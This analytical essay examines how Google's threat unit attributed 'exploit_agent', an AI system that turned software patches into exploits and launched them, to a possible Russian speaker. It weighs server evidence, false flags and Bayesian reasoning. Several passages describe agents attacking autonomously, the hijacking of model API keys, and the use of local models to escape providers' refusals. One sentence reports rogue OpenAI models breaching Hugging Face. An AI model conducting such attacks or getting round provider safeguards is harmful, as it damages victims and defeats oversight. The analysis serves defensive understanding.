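# Attribution of the Autonomous AI Attacks Google Reported in November 2026

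## What Google reported and how attacks are attributed

On 16 November 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the Google unit that tracks hackers, reported that it had discovered an AI system that found flaws in software, wrote code to exploit them and launched the attacks itself. GTIG calls the system exploit_agent. Some of its files contained comments in Russian, so the analysts inferred that a Russian speaker may have built or run it, but they did not name a group or government.

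Attribution is the judgement of who is responsible for a cyberattack, and it can be more or less specific. An analyst may be able to show only that the same people carried out two break-ins, or may be able to name the individual officer who did it. Evidence that two break-ins are linked is usually far from enough to identify a person. Attackers rent servers abroad, copy one another's tools, and sometimes plant clues to shift the blame. It therefore matters exactly which claim GTIG made in November.

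### GTIG, Mandiant and the report

Google formed GTIG by combining its Threat Analysis Group, which had tracked government-backed hackers for years, with the intelligence analysts of Mandiant, a security firm it bought in 2022. Mandiant also does incident response. Companies call it in after a break-in to work out how the intruders entered and what they took. This work gives GTIG evidence from inside victims' networks, which most outside researchers never see. In a May 2026 report on the misuse of AI, Google (2026) listed Mandiant's cases as a source alongside GTIG's own research and Gemini, its AI model.

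The November report is part of Google's AI Threat Tracker series, which had already appeared in February, May and September. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) is credited to Aurora Blum, Kelli Vanderlee, Jess Xia and David Mainor. "Agentic" refers to software that lets language models plan and carry out a series of actions with tools, rather than only answer questions as a chatbot does.

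The report also covers tools other than exploit_agent. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, an article for the trade site CyberScoop, Otto (2026) wrote that GTIG saw two open-source attack frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, in activity against an aerospace organisation in the United States and organisations across Asia. GTIG also described a China-nexus group building its own automated framework, probably for espionage. Otto does not link any of these to exploit_agent.

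Google published a short companion post the same day, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which also advertises Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini against such attacks. Google therefore has a commercial interest in the threat sounding new, which is a reason to give the slogan less weight than the findings, but not to doubt the forensic detail.

### How exploit_agent works

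When a developer releases a security patch, anyone with both versions of the code can compare them, and the difference often reveals the flaw. Human attackers have long made this comparison by hand. Anyone who has not installed the patch remains exposed. Specialists call a flaw that is already public and patched an n-day, while a zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not know about. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, notes that the November report focuses on n-days.

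According to Otto, exploit_agent chains together several AI agents that use both frontier models (the most capable available) and locally hosted models. The agents continuously compare the code of widely used software before and after each patch. When a fix appears, they infer what it repairs, draft an exploit and run it. GTIG found the system on an exposed staging server, a machine that attackers use to store and launch their tools.

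The mix of models affects attribution because a model rented from a provider leaves records with that provider, such as an account, a payment and the text of the requests, while a model on the attacker's own hardware leaves none of these. Otto mentions no provider's records in connection with exploit_agent, and traces GTIG's language finding entirely to files on the server.

The break-ins need not be sophisticated. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed issues, "just with much greater speed and scale" (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Google acknowledged, according to Matthews, that some exploits written by AI tools fail and that the tools tend to leave recognisable traces. After the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of purported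 exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Otto reports that most were probably AI-generated. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

### What "without a human in the loop" covers

In the passage that Otto quotes, GTIG wrote that attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". Otto's opening sentence goes further than that quotation and says there was no human "at any stage of the intrusion". Other trade reporters' headlines stayed closer to GTIG's words. Riley's (2026) headline, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, mentions only making exploits, and Markovic's (2026), *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, mentions only making and launching them.

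Vanderlee gave the most exact account to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She called it the first example GTIG had identified of a threat actor using language models to automate all three steps: discovering the vulnerability, writing the exploit code, and using it to gain unauthorised access to organisations.

Her description ends when the attacker gets in. In most intrusions, the attacker then explores the network, collects passwords, moves to other machines, sets up a way to return and takes what they came for. GTIG found scripts on the server for some of these later steps, including scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely). But neither Otto nor Information Age reports that the AI agents ran those scripts unattended.

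People also did much of the setup. Someone wrote or obtained the framework, set up a server and connected the models. One configuration file contained instructions for a human user on where to enter the access keys. A person may also have chosen the targets, since the victim data leaned towards French websites, but the published accounts don't establish how much of that choice the software made. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system could go from a published fix to an attempted break-in "without a person steering each step", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim of autonomy.

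GTIG has its own scale of autonomy, which also seems to include a human operator. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for the Washington outlet The Hill, wrote that GTIG's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5". Mancini explained this as AI models carrying out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. The detail about the operator is Mancini's paraphrase, not a quotation, and could be imprecise. If it is accurate, it fits with what Vanderlee said: nobody has to approve the individual exploit, but somebody runs the operation. There would then still be a person or group to find, which would make exploit_agent a different problem from the July 2026 breach of the AI start-up Hugging Face, where by Mancini's account the intruders were rogue OpenAI models.

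Trade press accounts of the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) differ on what GTIG had not yet observed ten weeks before the November report. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reported that GTIG had observed no fully autonomous attack pipelines in the wild. CyberInsider and Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reported the narrower finding that GTIG had not observed an autonomous pipeline for zero-days.

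The difference matters because exploit_agent works from patches. GTIG reversed its assessment in November only if the broad wording is accurate. Under the narrow wording, the assessment still held, because attackers had fully automated an easier task in which the vendor's own fix shows them where to look. The narrow wording is probably closer to what GTIG wrote, since two of the three outlets use it and someone summarizing a report is more likely to drop a qualifier like "zero-day" than to add one.

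Much of an attack could already run by itself in September. In the case SiliconANGLE describes, an attacker who Mandiant suspected was after money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions. The framework collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing its own errors and switching between network addresses without an operator. exploit_agent also automated finding the flaw and writing the exploit for it.

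### The levels of attribution

Analysts can answer the question "who did it?" at several levels, each of which takes a different kind of evidence.

| Level | What the analyst claims | Evidence it normally takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of activity | The same people, whoever they are, carried out these intrusions | Shared servers and domains, reused code, the same tools and habits |
| Language community | Whoever wrote or used the tools knows a given language | Comments in code, interface text, keyboard settings, chat messages |
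| Country link | The people work from a country, or their activity fits its interests | Working hours and holidays, network registrations, choice of victims, overlap with known groups |
| State sponsorship | A government directs, pays or tasks them | Payments, contracts, intercepted communications, human sources |
| Named unit or person | This office, or this individual, did it | Real identities behind online accounts, personnel records, seized devices, human sources |

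An analyst needs a different kind of evidence to move from one row to the next. Even a large amount of shared code can show that one team was behind ten intrusions without revealing who pays the team. Private companies often can't get past this point, because access to bank records, intercepts and informants is mostly limited to governments.

The SolarWinds hack shows how long attribution can take even when the evidence is good. In December 2020 the security company FireEye, then Mandiant's parent, disclosed that hackers had put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software. FireEye tracked the hackers only as a numbered cluster, UNC2452. In January 2021 US agencies linked the operation to a country, calling it "likely Russian in origin". In April the White House named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Mandiant took another year to merge UNC2452 into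 APT29, its name for a group it already associated with the SVR.

Mandiant reached the bottom row of the table on its own in a 2013 report, which argued that a group it called APT1 was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Its evidence included intrusions at 141 organisations over several years, connections from network addresses in Shanghai, where the unit had its headquarters, and the online personas of individual hackers. Mandiant also cited Chinese-language settings on the attackers' machines, but these would not have been enough by themselves. The US Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers the following year.

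AI companies now make such judgements as well. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused hackers sponsored by the Chinese state of using its models to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, as The Signal's *Google* (2026) recounts. Anthropic made its claim at the level of state sponsorship and could examine how the attackers had used its own model, whereas GTIG's analysts were looking at somebody else's server.

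### Names and confidence terms

Mandiant's naming scheme, which GTIG took over, conveys some of this information. UNC stands for "uncategorized", and analysts give a UNC number to a cluster of activity that seems to belong together but that they cannot yet place. As evidence accumulates, they may merge the cluster with another or give it a more settled name. APT, for "advanced persistent threat", generally marks a group that they believe works for a government, and FIN marks one that is after money. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*, an article on the May report, mentions a group with a settled name, APT45, and an uncategorized one, UNC2814, in the same sentence. The first name reflects a more mature judgement than the second, but an outsider could not tell this from the format.

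GTIG uses the word "nexus" for links to a country. It calls an actor "China-nexus" or "PRC-nexus" when it connects that actor to China, but the label alone does not mean GTIG has found that the Chinese state ordered the attack. The term is deliberately broad and can cover an intelligence officer, a contractor, or a group whose exact relationship to the government has not been established by outsiders. Adding "suspected" weakens the claim further. GTIG described "suspected Russia-nexus" activity in its May 2026 report, so by November it already had a term for a tentative link to Russia.

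Confidence terms are a separate matter. Security companies borrowed them from intelligence agencies, and the definitions that US agencies printed with their January 2017 assessment of Russian election interference are a fair guide:

- *High confidence* means that the judgement rests on good information from multiple sources. It does not mean certainty.
- *Moderate confidence* means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for more.
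- *Low confidence* means that the information is thin, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability.

All three confidence levels describe how solid the evidence is, while words like "likely" describe how probable the conclusion is. An analyst can think something likely on poor evidence. A confidence level also applies to only one particular judgement. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that in May GTIG expressed high confidence about an exploit that a criminal group had developed with AI. A company can be sure that AI helped write an exploit and still have very little idea whose AI it was.

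The November finding belongs in the second row of the table, the language community, and GTIG was tentative even about that. According to Information Age, GTIG inferred that a Russian-speaking threat actor *may* have "developed and/or operated" the framework. The "and/or" means that one person could have written the tool and another, who might not know any Russian, could have used it. Neither Information Age nor Otto reports a confidence level for the inference, or any overlap with earlier intrusions that would put the operator in a known cluster. Otto notes that the researchers did not name a group or a state.

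## The evidence found on the server

GTIG's published information about the people behind exploit_agent comes from one machine, the staging server they had left open to the internet. Besides the attack system, the server held data stolen from victims and scripts for the later steps of a break-in. An attacker's server can reveal more than a victim's network, because it may contain unfinished tools and notes the operators wrote for themselves. But if the same people ran other servers, GTIG may have seen only a small and unrepresentative part of their work.

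Leaving the server open was careless, but it doesn't mean the operators were amateurs. The security company SOCRadar examined another attacker's server that anyone could browse without a password. Its more than 8,400 files covered 14 months of activity. SOCRadar concluded that the operator was linked to Russia and that its activities included spying on Ukraine's defence and aerospace industry.

### The Russian-language text

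Programmers put comments in their code to explain what a line or file does. The computer skips comments, so they can be in any language, and people tend to use the one that is easiest for them or for the colleagues they expect to read the code. A configuration file holds a program's settings, so that a user can change them without touching the main code. One common setting is an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service to identify the account to charge. exploit_agent would normally have needed such keys to use commercial language models.

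GTIG based its inference about a Russian speaker on Russian-language comments in the code, according to Otto. Otto describes only one, an instruction in a configuration file to enter API keys for "auto-exploitation" there rather than in a chat. Two Russian-language retellings of Politico's story about the report give slightly different details. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) mentions Russian only in an "environment configuration file", a type of file where developers commonly store keys to keep them out of the code. NEWSru.co.il's *Politico* (2026) refers to comments and instructions in more than one configuration file.

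These descriptions are compatible, since programmers usually write instructions in a configuration file as comments. None of the three mentions a Russian manual or other technical documentation. Anyone who calls the finding "documentation" probably means these instructions. Neither Otto nor NEWSru.co.il reproduces the Russian text, and Otto doesn't say whether "auto-exploitation" is GTIG's translation or the operators' own term.

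The instruction about the keys also hints at how the operators worked. Whoever wrote it expected a person to open the file and fill in the keys. The writer may have meant to hand the tool to others, although programmers also write such notes to themselves. The meaning of "a chat" is less clear. It could be a window in which the user gave exploit_agent its orders, or a messaging group in which several operators shared passwords.

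It could also be a conversation with an AI coding assistant that wrote the file. Such assistants often advise users to put keys in a configuration file instead of pasting them into the conversation, and they usually reply in the user's language. In that case a model would have written the Russian, but somebody had probably been talking to it in Russian. All three readings are speculation, and Otto reports no explanation from GTIG.

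If the configuration file contained working API keys, they could be better evidence than the language around them, because investigators could trace them to a provider's records. But attackers often use other people's keys, and a hijacked key would lead investigators to another victim, at least at first. *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) describes Google's findings on "LLMjacking", in which intruders hijack accounts or API keys and run language models at the owner's expense. In some of Mandiant's cases, the charges passed $100,000 in a single day. Neither Otto nor Lazzaroni says whether GTIG found any keys in the file.

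### The French websites

The victim data suggested that the operators were interested in French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. Google did not name the organisations, as Lazzaroni notes, and did not confirm that all of them had been compromised. The operators did steal data, but the published accounts don't say how much of it was French, or whether it was stolen by exploit_agent or by a person using the other scripts on the server.

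The mix of sectors may reflect the software the victims ran more than anyone's interest in schools or entertainment. exploit_agent starts from a patch, so its potential victims are whoever runs the patched program. Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports*, a summary of reporting by the trade site SecurityWeek, specifies that the system compared versions of web application code. Google also mentioned analyses of Spectra, an add-on for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites. Lazzaroni cautions that these analyses don't prove Spectra has an exploitable flaw. But many magazines, entertainment sites and schools use WordPress, so a system looking for flaws in WordPress add-ons would find many potential victims among them even if nobody had picked those sectors.

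Software explains the focus on French sites less well, because WordPress sites are everywhere. Somebody may have given the system a list of French addresses or limited its scans to French networks. That would be a human choice, and it is the best sign on the server that the operators had a preference of their own. But it does little to identify them, because almost anyone might target French websites, including a Russian speaker or a French criminal.

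### The scripts and the language models

Most of the scripts are ordinary. The internal reconnaissance scripts map the other machines and accounts on a network once an intruder is inside, and the password-guessing scripts try to get into those accounts. Web shells are just as common. MITRE's *Server Software Component* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, classes them as a way to keep access to a server. Its examples include Sandworm, a Russian military hacking team, which used one in its 2022 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply. Criminals use web shells too, so finding them on a server hardly narrows down who owns it.

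One script deleted web shells that rival attackers had installed, which suggests that the operators expected to find other intruders on the servers they broke into. This is consistent with targeting publicly known flaws, since many attackers can find the same unpatched website. The script also suggests that the operators wanted to keep the access for themselves. A second intruder may use up the server's capacity, attract its owner's attention, or sell access that the first intruder hoped to sell.

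Criminals and spies both have reasons to want exclusive access to a server, so an intruder's wanting it doesn't show what the access is for. In January 2020 FireEye described an intruder who broke into Citrix network devices through a newly public flaw, removed other attackers' malware and left a private backdoor. FireEye suspected that the intruder was collecting access for a later campaign, but could not say what kind. Criminals who hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency also routinely remove competing programs. A spy would have a reason to do the same, because a criminal's conspicuous activity on the same server makes discovery more likely.

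The operators' use of both frontier and locally hosted models looks like a practical choice. Frontier models are better at hard tasks such as working out what a patch repairs, but their providers train them to refuse malicious requests and can close an abuser's account. A local model can be used without a provider account, and extra use costs little once the operator has the hardware. An operator could send difficult or harmless-looking work to a frontier model and do the rest on a local one. GTIG may not have established that the operators divided the work this way, and Otto doesn't mention it.

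Running a local model takes some technical skill and a suitable computer, but not a government budget. Otto doesn't say which models exploit_agent used. If one of them was Gemini, Google would have the provider's records and could know much more about the operators than it has published.

### Crime or espionage

Neither Otto nor Capstone Technologies Group reports that GTIG gave a motive for exploit_agent. Matthews calls the people using such tools "criminals", but the passages Otto quotes from the report use the neutral term "threat actors". GTIG does state a motive when it has grounds for one, as it did for the September credential thefts that SiliconANGLE reported.

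GTIG's findings look somewhat more like crime than state espionage. Entertainment and education websites are unlikely places to find state secrets, and the operators seem to have targeted known flaws in common web software, which exposes any organisation that patches late. The activity also closely resembles that of a Russian-speaking access broker described in CloudSEK's *Access for sale*. Access brokers break into organisations and sell the access to other criminals. This broker's tools included a web shell for attacking SAP business software and a Russian-language script for scanning large numbers of internet forums. The broker had also added more than 100 templates to a public vulnerability scanner, some of them for newly disclosed flaws, and used an autonomous AI framework for penetration testing. Such a broker would have an obvious use for exploit_agent and a reason to delete rivals'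 web shells.

There is still a case for espionage. The operator that SOCRadar studied ran mass, opportunistic attacks on internet-facing devices while spying on Ukraine, so indiscriminate break-ins don't rule out a more selective purpose. Russian intelligence has attacked French media before. In 2025 the French government blamed APT28, a group it ties to Russian military intelligence, for the 2015 sabotage of the broadcaster TV5Monde. Attackers can also use media companies' websites to spread false stories or infect their readers' devices. But an operation with aims like these would more likely target a few well-chosen outlets than a mixture of media, entertainment and education sites.

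Technical skill used to be another clue, because a group that could compare patches by hand, quickly and across many products, was more likely to be well funded. exploit_agent removes the need for such a team, and the GTIG report refers to the "low barrier to entry" for such frameworks. Matt Hartman, chief strategy officer of the security company Merlin, similarly said in the article Capstone summarises that AI was putting these capabilities within reach of smaller and less sophisticated groups. The quality of the tool is therefore no longer a good reason to suspect a state.

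Money is the more probable motive, but nothing reported from the server shows the operators selling access, demanding a ransom or mining cryptocurrency. Nothing shows them passing documents to a government either.

### What GTIG did not publish

GTIG named no group and no government, as Otto and NEWSru.co.il both report. Several other kinds of evidence that analysts use for attribution are missing from the published accounts:

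- *Links to known infrastructure or earlier intrusions.* No account mentions an address, a domain or a distinctive piece of code that the server shared with a group GTIG already tracks.
- *A money trail.* Someone may have paid for the server and the frontier models, and may have sold what they stole. The accounts mention no payments, cryptocurrency wallets or advertisements on criminal forums.
- *Victims.* Google gave neither a number nor names, so outsiders can't check whether the victims have anything in common besides their sector and country.
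- *Dates and working hours.* Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response*, a post on a compliance blog, noted three days after the report that it had no dates to cite. Dates would show how long the system had been running, and a record of the hours might suggest a time zone.
- *The flaws exploited.* The same post could not cite any. A list of them would let website owners look for traces of exploit_agent in their own logs, and perhaps find more victims.

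SOCRadar had more evidence for attributing the server it examined. It also found Russian text, in the operator's command history, but the operator's methods overlapped with those of groups that Ukraine's computer emergency response team tracks as UAC-0056 and UAC-0114, and the activity followed Moscow time. Based on all three, SOCRadar was highly confident of a link to Russia. For exploit_agent, the only evidence of this kind in the published accounts is Russian text, and GTIG's conclusion is correspondingly weaker.

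Google has been willing to name Russian groups in other cases. In June 2026 it published an analysis of STOCKSTAY, malware that it attributed to Turla, a Russia-linked espionage group. The analysts had examined the malware closely enough to describe how it created its encryption keys and suggest what an identifier in its configuration file stood for. Two days after the exploit_agent report, Mandiant described how a group called Cold Relic, also known as ColdRiver, had used data stolen from one American organisation to help break into another. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that US authorities have linked the group to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The intruders had stayed inside the first organisation's systems for several months, which gave investigators much more evidence than the exposed server and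 comments in the exploit_agent case.

GTIG therefore probably named nobody in November because it didn't have enough evidence. It may still know more than it published. The files on the server probably carried timestamps, for example, so GTIG should have at least a rough idea of when the operators were active. Security companies often withhold such details to protect victims or to avoid showing attackers how they were detected, and an outsider can't tell which of the missing items GTIG lacked and which it withheld.

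## What Russian-language text can and cannot show

Little else that GTIG published from the server helps to identify the operators, so the attribution depends on how much an analyst can infer from comments in Russian. It is easy to run together four claims:

1. The author of the comments wrote Russian.
2. The operator of exploit_agent reads Russian.
3. The operator is in Russia.
4. The Russian state is involved.

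GTIG's statement that a Russian speaker may have "developed and/or operated" the system is about the developer and the operator, not Russia. A state can also be involved when the operator lives in another country. Karim Baratov, a Canadian born in Kazakhstan who had advertised his services on Russian-language websites, broke into email accounts for FSB officers while living in Ontario.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) explains why the later claims are harder to establish. It divides an investigation into a technical level (how the intruders got in), an operational level (what kind of attack and attacker this was) and a strategic level (who is responsible, and why). Uncertainty tends to grow as analysts move from technical questions to political ones, and more technical detail doesn't necessarily reduce it. An analyst who infers a government's involvement from a comment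 in a configuration file is going from technical evidence to a strategic conclusion.

### From the author to the operator

The person or language model that wrote the comments could almost certainly write Russian, but may have had nothing to do with the attacks. Programmers copy code, comments included, from tutorials, forums and other people's projects. Attackers also share tools with one another.

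Information Age reports that the comments were in "an installation" of exploit_agent on one server. Other people may have other installations, in which case the Russian text could be evidence about whoever prepared the framework but not about the person who used this copy against French websites.

Ordinary cybercrime operations that recruit in Russian can include people from other countries. The organiser of NetWalker, a ransomware operation, recruited partners on Russian-language forums. One of its most successful partners was Sébastien Vachon-Desjardins, an IT worker from Quebec, whom a US court sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022. An analyst who had only NetWalker's files would probably have guessed wrong about where he was from.

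The instruction about API keys is better evidence about the operator than most comments would be, because its author probably expected whoever filled in the keys to read Russian. It still isn't conclusive, since a user who knows no Russian could translate the file with software.

### From the Russian language to Russia

About 250 million people speak Russian, but Russia has fewer than 150 million inhabitants. Russian is an official language in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Millions of people in Ukraine grew up speaking it, and the Baltic states, Germany, Israel and the United States have large Russian-speaking communities.

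Russian is also one of the main working languages of organised cybercrime. Members of forums such as Exploit and XSS use it to trade tools and stolen access, wherever they live. In July 2025, after a French-led investigation, police arrested the suspected administrator of XSS in Kyiv. Yaroslav Vasinskyi, who carried out one of the largest attacks with the REvil ransomware, is also Ukrainian. REvil was a Russian-speaking group on any reading of GTIG's phrase, but investigators could not have known from the language alone to look for him in Ukraine.

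Other evidence could narrow down the operator's location. Much criminal malware written by Russian speakers checks the victim's keyboard settings and shuts itself down if it finds Russian or the language of a neighbouring country. Its developers include this check because the Russian authorities have largely tolerated criminals who don't attack victims in Russia. If exploit_agent had a rule against attacking Russian sites, that would be a better sign of an operator in or near Russia than Russian-language comments, however many there were, although an impostor could add such a rule too. The published accounts don't mention such a rule.

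Even a Russian network address that correctly placed an operator in Russia would not prove that the operator was Russian. The security company Trend Micro found North Korea-aligned actors using Russian address ranges to reach dozens of rented servers, from which they visited job-recruitment sites and cryptocurrency services. Some of the machines they used to crack cryptocurrency wallet passwords also had Russian addresses. Trend Micro's data suggested that some North Korean IT workers were themselves in Russia, while others worked from China and Pakistan.

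A Russian speaker who works for a government may work for one other than Russia's. In 2021 Mandiant linked UNC1151, a group that targets Ukraine and its neighbours, to the government of Belarus. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources that investigators can bring to a case the "aperture". They argue that a wide aperture matters most for political questions, because exploit code rarely reveals a motive.

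One example is Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at US government departments, contractors and universities that came to light in 1998. The US military's investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They needed this additional evidence to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

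### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much the comments should change an analyst's mind. **Every number in it is invented.** It uses Bayes' rule, which combines how likely an explanation seemed beforehand (the prior) with how much better the evidence fits that explanation than another.

Suppose there are 1,000 attack servers like this one, and the analyst thinks, before reading any comments, that 30% of the operators speak Russian. That makes 300 Russian-speaking operators and 700 others. If 60% of the Russian speakers leave Russian comments on their servers and only 3% of the others do, Russian comments are 20 times as likely when the operator speaks Russian.

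Of the 300 Russian speakers, 180 leave Russian comments, and so do 21 of the other 700. Russian speakers therefore run 180 of the 201 servers with Russian comments, or about 90%. On these assumptions, the comments are strong evidence that a Russian speaker runs the server.

The result depends heavily on the 3% figure. If borrowed code and planted text put Russian comments on the servers of 15% of the operators who don't speak Russian, that makes 105 servers instead of 21. Russian speakers then run 180 of the 285 servers with Russian comments, or about 63%. The evidence from the server is the same, but the estimate changes because the analyst is less sure that Russian comments are rare among people who don't speak Russian.

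The prior matters as well:

| Prior that the operator speaks Russian | Result if 3% of other operators have Russian comments | Result if 15% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 30% | 90% | 63% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% |

The same evidence gives much weaker support for attributing the attacks to the Russian state. If 15% of Russian-speaking attackers work for a state, and they leave Russian comments as often as criminals do, then 27 of the 180 Russian-speaking operators who left comments work for a state. That is about 13% of the 201 servers in the first version of the example and about 9% of the 285 in the second. The figure for Russia alone would be lower, because the 15% also includes attackers working for Belarus and every other government with Russian-speaking hackers.

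The comments raise the chance of a state operator only because they raise the chance of a Russian speaker. Before reading them, the analyst would have put the chance of a Russian-speaking state operator at 4.5% (15% of 30%). The comments nearly triple that to 13%, which is still far too low to attribute the attacks to a state. Anyone who infers Kremlin involvement from Russian text alone is in effect assuming that close to 100% of Russian-speaking operators work for the state, rather than 15%.

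State hackers may also be more careful than criminals. Rid and Buchanan's rule of thumb is that bureaucratic organisations with experienced operators and standard procedures make fewer mistakes than lone activists. If state operators left Russian comments 30% of the time and criminals 60%, the 13% would fall to about 7%.

Nobody has good measurements of any of these rates. Investigators identify only a minority of attackers, and those may be unusually careless. So the example can't give a probability for exploit_agent, but it does show that the language claim depends most on how often Russian text turns up on the servers of people who don't speak Russian.

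### Planted clues

Some attackers have planted Russian on purpose. In early 2017, researchers were investigating attacks on Polish banks and on more than 100 organisations in 31 countries. According to Security Affairs, the defence company BAE Systems analysed half a dozen samples of the malware and found Russian words in Latin letters in the commands it exchanged with its control server.

According to The Washington Times (2017), BAE researchers found many Russian words "translated incorrectly" in banking malware, some so badly that their meaning had changed completely. They concluded that the writers were not native speakers and that the Russian appeared to be a false flag, meaning evidence planted to blame someone else. CyberScoop reported that one of the words was "podgotovkaskotiny", which means roughly "preparation of livestock" and has no obvious connection to banking. Researchers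 attributed the attacks to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

This is the closest known precedent for a false reading of the exploit_agent comments, because the planted evidence was Russian text. Jake Williams, founder of the security firm Rendition InfoSec, told CyberScoop he guessed the North Koreans had done it intentionally, but that the reason was "anyone's guess". If he was right, a false flag can't be ruled out just because it seems to make no sense for a particular attacker.

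A year later somebody framed Lazarus for an attack on the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Games. Part of it wiped files in much the same way as earlier Lazarus malware. The security company Kaspersky then described a more striking match on its research blog, Securelist. The match was in the "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a finished program to list the tools used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer was identical to the one in known Lazarus samples.

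Kaspersky's analysts concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus sample. Identical headers normally suggest that the same people built both programs on the same set-up, but this header did not match the program it was in. It indicated that the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a tool from the 1990s. The program, however, contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.

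They also found a version of the wiper whose header looked genuine. Its timestamp was 10:42 on the day of the attack, less than two hours after the malware had hit hotels in Pyeongchang. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay from this version, so they were probably in a hurry. They seem to have forgotten to add the fake header. Kaspersky had noticed the resemblance to Lazarus by 13 February but did not name anyone, because the match "seemed too good to be true".

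Governments did not say publicly who was responsible until October 2020. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers, according to the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020). A US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) names two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, as developers of parts of Olympic Destroyer. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, the indictment also alleges that the hackers made the code look like Lazarus's work. Prosecutors have not had to prove these accusations at a trial.

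The CIA's Marble tool, which often comes up in the same discussions, is weaker evidence. WikiLeaks published its source code in March 2017. Marble scrambled the text inside CIA malware so that investigators could not trace the malware to the agency through distinctive phrases. The code included test examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi, and WikiLeaks argued that the CIA could use these to make malware look foreign.

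Marble could handle foreign-language text, and an operator could have inserted some as a decoy. The foreign-language examples may also have been there because the programmers needed to check that the scrambler worked on other alphabets. WikiLeaks showed no operation in which the CIA had planted foreign-language text. Marble supports the already accepted view that a capable agency could fake Russian text, but it is little evidence of how often anyone does.

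The known cases can't show how common planted text is, because a successful false flag would not be among them. Researchers caught the planted Russian text in 2017 because it was full of mistakes, and the false header in 2018 because it didn't match the program.

Analysts' expectations can make the problem worse. Rid and Buchanan warn that investigators may interpret evidence to fit what they or their superiors already believe. Many people in the security industry expect Russian speakers to be behind a criminal attack on Western websites, often with good reason, so Russian is an especially good choice for a forger who wants a false clue to be accepted without much checking.

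### What language models change

Before language models, analysts could learn a lot from how well an attacker wrote. The Lazarus programmers gave themselves away with mistranslated Russian. Rid and Buchanan describe how fluency was the clue in Careto, a spying operation that Kaspersky exposed in 2014. Its control servers were spread across countries such as Malaysia, Austria and Singapore, but the programmers had worked on machines with Spanish-language settings and used slang that Kaspersky thought very uncommon for a non-native speaker. One encryption key seemed to be a contraction of a Spanish oath.

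A language model can remove both kinds of clue. An attacker who speaks no Russian can now easily generate comments in idiomatic Russian. A native speaker who lets a model write the comments will leave fewer of the spelling habits and private jokes that might have linked the code to forum posts. Good Russian is therefore weaker evidence of a Russian-speaking author than it was in 2017. GTIG released an image of the comments, which Information Age reprinted, but the published accounts don't discuss whether the Russian reads like a native speaker's.

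A model may have written the Russian text even if the attacker didn't intend to deceive anyone. Coding assistants tend to write comments in the language of the request or of the comments already in the file, although some default to English. An assistant may have written the advice about API keys, but that is only an inference from how assistants behave. If so, the text is still evidence of a Russian speaker, but only of one who was using the assistant when it wrote the file. That person may or may not have carried out the attacks.

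GTIG has used comments to detect a model's work before. Google's May 2026 report described criminals who planned to break into many systems through a zero-day in a popular web-based system administration tool. Their exploit, a Python script, let an attacker with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication.

GTIG was highly confident that AI had helped, based on the script's structure and content. The script was full of docstrings, explanatory notes within Python code, that read like teaching material. One gave an invented score on CVSS, the security industry's scale for the severity of flaws. No official score existed because the vendor did not yet know about the flaw. The script also had detailed help menus and a clean, textbook-like layout, which few criminals would bother with for their own tools.

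The invented score is the best of these clues, because models are known for making up plausible details and a human has little reason to. The tidy style is weaker evidence, since some people write tidy code. Even together, these clues show only that a model helped. GTIG didn't believe the model was Gemini, and the script's style did not reveal which criminal had typed the request.

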